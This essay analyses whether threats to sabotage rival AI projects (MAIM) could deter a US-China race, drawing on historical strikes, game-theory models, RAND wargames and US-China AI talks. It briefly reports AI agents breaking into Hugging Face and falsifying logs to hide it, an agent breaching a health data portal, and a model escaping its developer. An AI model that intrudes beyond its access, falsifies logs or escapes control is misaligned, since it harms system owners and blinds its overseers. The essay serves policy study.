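States have several times attacked or sabotaged a rival's facilities to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The reactor never produced plutonium for a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it took the Gulf War and intrusive inspections to stop it.

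Israel had more success in Syria, where it bombed a reactor in 2007. The Syrians had built it with North Korean help and never replaced it.

The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated that this had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was shorter because Iran replaced the broken machines and its production of enriched uranium recovered.

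In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several of the country's nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack, using its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

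The attacks on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programs delayed them by between a few months and a few years, and Iraq worked harder on a bomb afterwards. Delay may matter more in AI. Recent estimates put Chinese models about three to nine months behind American ones, so setting American developers back two years would easily put China ahead if the United States did not respond. It would also allow time for research on controlling AI. But an attack that persuaded Americans to treat AI as a wartime project, as Iraq did with its bomb, could shorten the delay and make any agreement much harder to reach.

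All of these targets were much weaker than the countries that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. American interest in preventive attack has also focused on weaker enemies. According to a RAND study, American leaders promised after the September 11 attacks to strike potential adversaries first, and had in mind terrorists and the states that might supply them with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

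The record is more reassuring when the target has nuclear weapons. In 1969, during the Soviet Union's border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few ways of hitting Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union did not attack. The United States had studied an attack before China's first test and decided against it. If two superpowers held back from attacking a poor country with a tiny arsenal or none, China would need an extraordinary reason to bomb data centres in the United States.

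### Copied weights and dispersed computing

An AI project depends on chips, which an attacker can destroy, and on weights and know-how, which are much harder to eliminate. Weights can be copied, unlike the hard-to-make materials that a nuclear programme depends on. The illustrative frontier model described earlier fits on a portable drive. If its developers keep copies in several places, they could still run it on any surviving chips after an attack on the data centre that trained it.

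An attack during training could set the developer back by months, but only if it also destroyed the copies of the model saved along the way. Once the model is finished, an attacker can do little except limit how many copies of it can run. That would still matter, because an intelligence recursion needs vast numbers of chips to run automated researchers and their experiments.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that attacks would stop a determined country. Its developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere or distribute training across several sites so that no single one was essential.

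The growth of the industry also helps the defender. As noted earlier, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If an attack destroyed half of a country's AI chips but left its suppliers untouched, and its purchases kept growing at that rate, the country would regain its old computing power in a little over five months. If it lost 90 per cent of its chips, it would need about eight months. Recovery would take longer in practice, because the country would also have to build new data centres and power supplies.

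Attacking the chip factories would set a rival back for longer than attacking its chips. But most of the factories are in Taiwan, which supplies many of the chips that China smuggles in or rents abroad, and an attack there would probably start a war. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a war more likely, even if nobody planned it, by adding to the tension over the island.

Because weights are so easy to copy, China could also fall back on theft, a safer option. Wildeford and Delaney think it would very likely succeed. In a comment below their essay, a defender of MAIM replied that theft is itself a kind of "maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That stretches the term, since theft leaves the American project running and gives a second country the same dangerous technology. It may prevent domination, but it does nothing to stop anyone from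 losing control of a superintelligence. A stolen copy would also fall behind quickly during a recursion unless China had enough chips to continue the research.

### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the United States could deter an attack on its AI projects. They report that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination, which may never come, to the risk of a nuclear war in the next few days.

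The United States could make this threat more explicit by committing to massive retaliation. It could also protect its data centres and hide its research progress, so that China would not know when or where to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear red lines. This strategy would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which some politicians would be reluctant to give up. A president who slowed American AI because of a Chinese threat would face accusations of giving in to blackmail.

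Wildeford and Delaney add that nobody knows whether a country could still retaliate after an advanced AI-enabled attack. This objection seems weaker if the attack hits only data centres, because the victim's nuclear forces would be untouched. It is uncertain whether a president would use them over the loss of some buildings and chips, particularly if few people had died. The United States would more likely attack Chinese data centres in return. If each country destroyed nine-tenths of the other's AI chips, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China, so China would have run a serious risk of war and still be well behind.

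An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by staying anonymous. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make this easier, because it could imitate another country's coding style and methods. An attack by a large group of AI agents might have no obvious operator. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that threats to punish limited or deniable attacks will be hard to make believable. He describes three ways of preventing attacks on AI projects: making them less likely to succeed, threatening to punish them, and making peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology. Anonymous sabotage weakens the threat of punishment, but stronger defences still work against an unknown attacker.

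Poor attribution could have opposite effects on the chance of war. China would be more willing to sabotage an American project if it expected to get away with it. But the United States might blame China for sabotage by someone else, or for an ordinary fault. In a tense period, a third country that wanted the two to fight could imitate Chinese hackers so that Washington would blame China.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge that MAIM does not resemble MAD by arguing that sabotage can deter a builder who doesn't know who the saboteur is. This is a fair answer, but they leave out the saboteur's side of the decision. If China expects the United States to identify it and retaliate, it may decide not to attack, and the United States will have less reason to expect its AI project to fail. MAIM therefore works best when retaliation is unlikely, whereas MAD requires it to be almost certain.

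### When waiting looks worse

Waiting gives a frightened government time to find out whether its intelligence is right. Meanwhile, the rival's project might fail, or the government might catch up or make its nuclear forces safer. If attacks will soon become much harder, waiting looks worse, and the government may act on evidence it would otherwise consider too weak.

Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would make an attack more or less likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, confusing period before AGI arrives, when governments may badly misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because governments would know what to expect. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, writes in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous. He warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if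 it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The RAND study of preventive attack supports Brundage, finding that leaders who expect rapid change are more likely to attack. Kreps may be right that both countries would be calmer once they understood AGI, but they would first have to get through any period in which only one of them had it.

Defensive measures can also give a rival more reason to attack early, while they are still unfinished. The RAND study recommends spreading AI work over many protected data centres, with spare capacity, so that losing a few would matter little. Frelinger and Mueller want similar resilience, along with better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, as part of a strategy that does not try to win the race or slow it down. Once this work was complete, an attack would be harder and would delay the project less. But if China thought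 it had only two years before American AI became too hard to sabotage, it might feel pressure to attack within that time. Building many ordinary data centres would probably cause less alarm than building one enormous bunker.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM could come to depend on missile threats alone, so the order in which a country improves its defences matters too. If American companies kept out all Chinese hackers and spies, China could no longer quietly corrupt a training run or shut down a data centre for a week, and would have to choose between bombing and doing nothing. It would nearly always do nothing, so MAIM would deter much less. But if China were desperate enough to act, it would have to start with an act of war.

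AI projects could become harder to sabotage by cyberattack without anyone intending it. AI companies need good security against criminals and terrorists, and they increasingly isolate their models from the internet for safety. Missile defences for data centres are much further off. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 have also made a physical attack easier to imagine, although those data centres did not belong to a frontier AI project in a nuclear-armed country.

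### Does the danger come from the race itself?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, for the danger that a state attacks too early or panics after a sudden breakthrough. They think a country such as Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least give frightened governments other options before they reached that point.

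Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge by Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues that a threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the phrase describes the bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think governments need little persuading to prepare for sabotage, since intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals and finding ways to disrupt their technology.

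Preparing to disrupt a data centre is very different from doing it. States have probably spent years studying how to damage each other's power grids, but in peacetime they have mostly refrained from causing serious blackouts in nuclear-armed countries. Wildeford and Delaney note that most governments see training an AI model as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work, that view would have to change greatly, and the change would also make war easier to justify if the threat failed.

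The dispute depends partly on how likely an attack would be without MAIM. If war would be likely anyway, clearer threats and agreed limits could reduce the danger. But the RAND study found that the absolute chance is low, though higher when leaders believe AGI will be decisive, and MAIM requires spreading that belief. Mazarr thinks threats of sabotage would probably fail to deter and could leave both countries ready to attack at short notice. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case if leaders come to believe, regardless of what strategists tell them, that superintelligence will be decisive. That seems increasingly likely as AI improves, and it would then be better to have some agreed warnings and inspections in place.

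### American plans for intervening against China

Most participants in this debate cast China as the attacker because the United States is ahead. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, also considers the reverse. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

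The CNAS report's recommendation on intervention is fairly cautious and does not call for an attack. In the exercise mentioned earlier, officials would consider when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. CNAS also wants Washington to track the resources going into AGI and the abilities of the most advanced systems, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Stealing a finished system would be an alternative to destroying it.

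Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme and a former White House official, said at an online event that the United States should start preparing for extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from achieving AGI. He wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to begin working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

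American strikes would face the same obstacles as Chinese ones. China has nuclear weapons, its developers can copy their model weights, and many Chinese companies have already published theirs for anyone to download. The United States could hit Chinese data centres more easily than China could hit American ones, and export controls would make it harder for China to replace its chips. But the United States is already far ahead in computing power, so it would usually have less to fear from waiting. The case for an attack would be strongest if American leaders believed they were about to lose a monopoly on AGI, a situation in which preventive war is relatively likely, according to the RAND study.

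An exercise would at least make officials estimate how long a strike would be likely to delay China's project, and how China would be likely to retaliate, while they still had time to reject a bad plan. But the exercise would be hard to keep secret. If Beijing learned that the Pentagon was studying strikes on its data centres, it would have good reason to disperse them and hide its progress, and American intelligence would then find it harder to tell whether China was close to AGI.

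## What do formal models and simulated crises predict?

No state has yet attacked another's frontier AI project, so officials planning for such an attack have no earlier case to study. Some researchers instead model the situation as a mathematical game, in which two states choose between a few options and each combination of choices has a payoff. Others give former officials an invented crisis and watch what they decide.

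In a mathematical game, researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Two states with survivable nuclear arsenals are in equilibrium when neither attacks, because attacking would bring ruinous retaliation. Restraint is also an equilibrium in some models of AI competition, but not in others.

### The price of a nuclear first strike

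*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the nuclear case, a state that strikes first loses I whatever the outcome. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and the attacker gains V. Otherwise, the enemy retaliates and the attacker suffers damage D. A state that waits keeps what it has, for a payoff of zero.

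Striking is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average. Setting this to zero and solving for V gives the smallest prize that would justify an attack:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. With an even chance of success, V* is (1 + 50) / 0.5, or 102, so the prize has to be worth slightly more than the damage from retaliation. With a one-in-ten chance, V* rises to 910. If the enemy could not retaliate, D would be 0, and V* with an even chance of success would be 2.

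The formula also shows why strategists worry about a "splendid" first strike. If better sensors and missile defences raised the chance of success to 99 per cent, V* would fall to about 2, even with retaliation as destructive as before. Like most such models, this one assumes that leaders calmly weight gains and losses by their probabilities. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which is false if the enemy may be about to strike.

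### Why Tan finds no such brake on AGI

Tan uses "AGI" to mean a system that far surpasses humans, which is closer to superintelligence. In the model, two states race to deploy it, and the first to do so pays I. The probability that the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intended, is again π. If it is aligned, the first state wins V and the second gets almost nothing. If it is misaligned, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D, including the one that waited.

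The leader's average payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π. With I at 1 and an even chance of alignment (π = 0.5), that threshold is 2, the same as for a nuclear attack on an enemy that can't retaliate. Raising D from 100 to a million would not change the threshold. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

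A state with no rival would take the catastrophe into account and wait until V reached 102. Between 2 and 102, competition drives states to deploy a system even though each expects to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A greater danger widens the region because it raises the upper limit while the lower one stays at 2. A planner who counted the harm to both countries would wait even longer, until V reached 202.

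In the model, waiting allows more safety research, which makes alignment more likely, but a state that fears coming second gives up that research time. The chance of alignment is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate at which the research succeeds. If λ were 0.2 a year, the chance would reach 50 per cent after about three and a half years and 90 per cent after about eleven and a half.

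If each state believes its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, D returns to the calculation, but it encourages racing. The threshold becomes (I − D(π₁ − π₂)) / π₁, where π₁ is the chance of alignment if the state deploys first and π₂ is the chance if its rival does. With the numbers above, an American official who gave American AI a 50 per cent chance of alignment and Chinese AI 49 per cent would have a threshold of zero, and would want to deploy first however small the prize. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have defended their own part in the race on similar grounds.

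Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It could speed up the race if each side blamed it on the other's carelessness. OpenAI's pause after a model escaped in September 2026 lasted 11 days, too short for the company to lose much of its lead.

### Three assumptions behind the result

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. Suppose V is 50, which is inside the suicide region, and each state has an even chance of finishing first if both race. The table shows a state's average payoff from Tan's formulas, counting the payoff as zero if both wait.

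| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −50 |
| State races | −26 | −38 |

Each state does better by matching its rival's choice, so there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both wait. A state should race only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above about 68 per cent. If D, the danger of the technology, rises from 100 to 1,000, this threshold rises to about 98 per cent. A more dangerous technology therefore encourages restraint, as long as each state has some hope that the other will hold back.

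Tan acknowledges this and describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. According to Tan, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND covers the choice made before a race starts. They found that mutual restraint can be stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, and the practical question is whether the United States and China can still call off the race.

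Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. If the second state could count on a share of the prize, the states would have less reason to hurry. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive 49.5 per cent of the prize for the threshold to rise from 2 to the planner's 202. A winner is unlikely to give away that much, but a country that could quickly copy the leader's models might get a large share anyway.

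The assumption in Tan's model that matters most for MAIM is that no state can sabotage the leader. States in the model can only deploy or wait, so one that falls behind cannot interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in that position to sabotage the leader.

If each state has a chance q of disabling the other's project before it finishes, the threshold for racing becomes I / ((1 − q)π). With π at 0.5, the threshold rises from 2 to only 4 if sabotage works half the time, and to 20 if it works nine times in ten. Sabotage would have to work about 98 per cent of the time to raise the threshold to 102, as in the nuclear case. The catastrophe still cancels out, because stopping a project removes the danger to both states equally.

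Punishment works better, because it falls on the builder alone. If sabotage works nine times in ten, and each success also inflicts 10 in other losses on the builder, such as data centres it uses for ordinary business, the threshold rises from 20 to 200. Tan uses similar reasoning to propose requiring developers to post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system. To match the planner's threshold, the deposit would have to be twice one state's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

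Sabotage may also harm the state that carries it out. If a state that waits has to accept even a small risk of war to stop its rival, waiting becomes less attractive. If that risk were equivalent to a loss of 0.5, half the loss from the race itself, the threshold of 20 without punishment would drop to 10. Tan's conclusion is therefore much weaker if sabotage is reliable, does little harm to the attacker and badly hurts the builder, but it largely holds otherwise.

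### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If a superintelligence escapes control, everyone loses C. A state that prefers subordination to extinction would set C above zero, and one that thinks extinction is much worse than failing to win would set it well above 1.

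In the model, which has four possible outcomes, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The researchers chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI experts, whose median estimates for extinction are nearer 5 per cent but who give higher odds to other disasters.

| Outcome | Leading state | Lagging state | When it happens |
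|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear defeat more than a loss of control |
| Trust | Does what it expects its rival to do | Does the same | Both prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader is confident and cautious, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear a loss of control enough to pause |

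Two thresholds for C separate these outcomes. A state will join its rival in pausing if C is at least

(W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

It will pause even while its rival races if C is at least

(sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Here s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner stays in control. Q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is.

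For two equally matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds for C, the cost of losing control, are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is 1, both race. If C is 5, both may pause, but only if they trust each other. If C is 10, both pause whether or not they trust each other. The cost of losing control therefore affects whether the states race, whereas in Tan's model it does not.

The outcome also depends on the gap between the two states. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both race, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. An American president might therefore slow down from a position of strength and find that China had sped up. The leader would also be most tempted to use sabotage in this situation, an option that Roussel and colleagues leave out.

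A mutual pause becomes easier when winning matters less or the outcome is less certain. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equally matched states to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint gives less advantage when luck matters more.

These results depend on a generous view of pausing. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real pause would help only if researchers used it to solve the problem of control and the other side could verify it. The model also uses s to set both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, it would therefore add less speed, and the thresholds would be about 2.9 and 5.2. Two equal rivals would then need more fear to agree on a pause, but less to pause without trusting each other.

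Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They point to the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic AI risks at a 2023 summit in Britain, and to the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence predates 2026, and Donald Trump's declaration in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins suggests a high value for W. They also acknowledge that leaders facing an election may not act on their country's long-term interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

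In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026), who write from outside economics, also argue on grounds of self-interest that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The two-state models above support this only if each government fears losing control of AI more than losing the race, and has some reason to expect the other to hold back.

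### What happens when states can sabotage each other

The RAND model in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage. It starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other.

Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose the United States and China each get 3 if neither sabotages the other's AI and 1 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each country then does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

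In Root's basic game, competitors sabotage each other as a normal part of competing, rather than in response to a dangerous bid for superintelligence. This counts against MAIM, whose supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will mostly go unused.

Repeating a game often makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to cheat tomorrow. With the invented payoffs, a country gains 1 by cheating and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last if the chance of another round is above one in three. Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the possibility of preemptive strikes. A plausible reason is that sabotage leaves the victim weaker in the next round, and a single breakthrough could end the game.

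The last version of Root's model adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of powerful systems to others. These dangers could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Although Root's model starts from sabotage, Root agrees with Roussel and colleagues that a large enough shared danger can change what is rational.

A broader objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Sabotage is less certain and less destructive than nuclear retaliation, and if the gains from building superintelligence are almost limitless, the argument goes, states will keep trying to build it whatever their rivals threaten.

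The claim that the prize is limitless is too strong, because it implies that nuclear retaliation would not deter anyone either. If victory were infinitely valuable, any chance of it would justify any loss. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finite payoffs and a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, although it may require the players to choose at random.

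The objection is stronger when a rival can't see a bid for superintelligence. Suppose that making a bid lowers the builder's payoff by 1, and success raises it by 50. Sabotage always works but lowers the rival's payoff by 10 because it risks retaliation, while a successful bid by the builder lowers it by 100. The rival should attack if the builder bids, but the builder should hold back if it expects an attack. If the builder holds back, the rival has no reason to attack, and the builder should then bid. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium the builder makes a secret bid 10 per cent of the time and the rival attacks 98 per cent of the time. Because the rival can't see whether a bid is under way, nine in ten of its attacks would hit a harmless project.

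If the rival can see a bid in time, it can wait and attack only when a bid happens. It would attack, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The builder knows this and never bids. The same payoffs therefore produce stable deterrence if the rival can see a bid in time, and almost constant sabotage if it can't. This supports Abecassis's view that visibility is MAIM's biggest problem, and gives Hendrycks and Khoja good reason to put so much hope in inspections.

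### The "Cyber Surprise" exercise

People under pressure may not behave like the states in these models. RAND has been running exercises called Day After AGI to see how officials might respond to sudden advances in AI. Each scenario combines an urgent crisis with a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

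The most relevant scenario is "Cyber Surprise". The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency.

In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software by itself. As it starts work, American spies lose access to Chinese networks they have been inside for years, because the system is fixing the flaws that let them in. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't rule out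 a third party, or an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

Many players wanted to escalate, even though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do, how American models compared with it, or who had carried out the attacks. They argued for sabotaging the system or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power more than a temporary setback.

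LING MAO began by repairing China's own software, and this defensive step was the first thing to alarm the players. That gives some support to the MAIM proposal that states should avoid hardening their AI projects. But the proposal would be difficult to follow, because no government would leave known flaws in its networks to reassure foreign spies.

The players' behaviour fits Root's model better than Tan's or Roussel's, since they quickly turned to sabotage. But the scenario gave them a closing window, and at least some of them were likely to want to use it. A second version in which American access was secure would help show whether the closing window caused the aggression. The players also risked nothing by recommending an attack, whereas a real president would face Chinese retaliation.

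Predd and colleagues found in the Two Moonshots exercise that players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. RAND's separate study of preventive attack also found that beliefs about the value of AGI matter a great deal. The exercise doesn't prove that the belief causes the aggression, because people who already favour a hard line against China may also be more likely to believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate.

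Attribution was also a problem in other exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026 by groups that included former federal officials. In the scenario, China uses online propaganda to exploit American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to choose a response.

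RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, including plays of Cyber Surprise, and reports what the participants believed governments would need in such a crisis. This helps identify gaps in planning. In Cyber Surprise, for instance, players repeatedly asked for plans covering infrastructure, economic disruption and work with allies. The games are much weaker evidence of how likely such a crisis is, or how often a real government would attack.

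### Breakwater and the problem of watching deterrence work

RAND built another game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game about competitors who might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival's progress towards AGI. The researchers want to know when players would do this, how their beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

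The results of the mathematical models depend on these same variables, so Breakwater could eventually test whether people respond to them as the models predict. For now, RAND presents its lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They are not a forecast of what Washington or Beijing would do.

In historical cases, when a state does nothing after receiving a threat, outsiders usually can't tell whether the threat worked or the state never planned to act. Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a wargame can show a player preparing to attack, receiving a threat and then changing course. They designed a game called Tantalus to compare deterrence in cyberspace with nuclear and conventional deterrence, and they use games as experiments, with enough players for statistical analysis.

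A similar experiment on MAIM would have to put players in charge of a superintelligence project and see whether a threat of sabotage made them give it up. Cyber Surprise tested the other half of the theory, whether officials would attack a rival's system once it existed. They were quite willing to, which makes the threat more credible, but China had already built LING MAO, so their willingness came too late to deter anyone.

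Everyone in Cyber Surprise also played an American, so the exercise could not show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American attack. In July 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS tried a different approach in the exercise behind *Red Kraken*. Members of two House committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The agent could respond to the American players' moves, but the operations it was trained on were against ordinary targets, and China has never had to decide whether to attack a superintelligence project. Chinese officials would make better players, but those who know how their government would respond have good reason not to reveal it in an American exercise.

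## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what else is proposed?

American and Chinese officials began talking regularly about AI in 2026. The agreements they have announced concern accidents, misuse and human control of weapons. None involves a threat to sabotage the other country's AI projects.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They gave up little by promising this, since neither country seemed to want a computer to make that decision, and neither could check what the other was doing. The promise also didn't cover AI that advises the people who decide. A person can still start a war because of a faulty warning, such as the false alarm from a warning system that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983.

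Little more happened until May 2026, when Donald Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI.

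Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, confirmed that there would be a "protocol". He told CNBC that its main purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This resembles the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Both governments can want that without competing any less with each other.

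In September, a few days before Xi's return visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

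During the visit from 23 to 25 September, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### "Super Intelligence" in one text, "AI" in the other

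In its account of the September agreement, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". These passages from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) are quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

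Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (2026), but used the words "artificial intelligence (AI)". According to China's official readout of the presidents' conversation, which also uses "AI", the two countries can "continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to continue exchanges through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important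 pathway' for global governance*.

This difference could make it harder to draw a red line. Strategists use "superintelligence" only for the far more capable AI that MAIM is supposed to stop one state from building alone. An American official who now warns China about "super intelligence" could mean that or a chatbot. David Abecassis's conditions for deterrence include communicating the line clearly, and Washington has made the most obvious word for it ambiguous.

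### What the incident channel could do

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely reason to use it was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Such break-ins had already happened elsewhere. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

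If agents like these got into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack. A quick message from Washington explaining what had gone wrong could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

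Triolo thinks both countries must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel.

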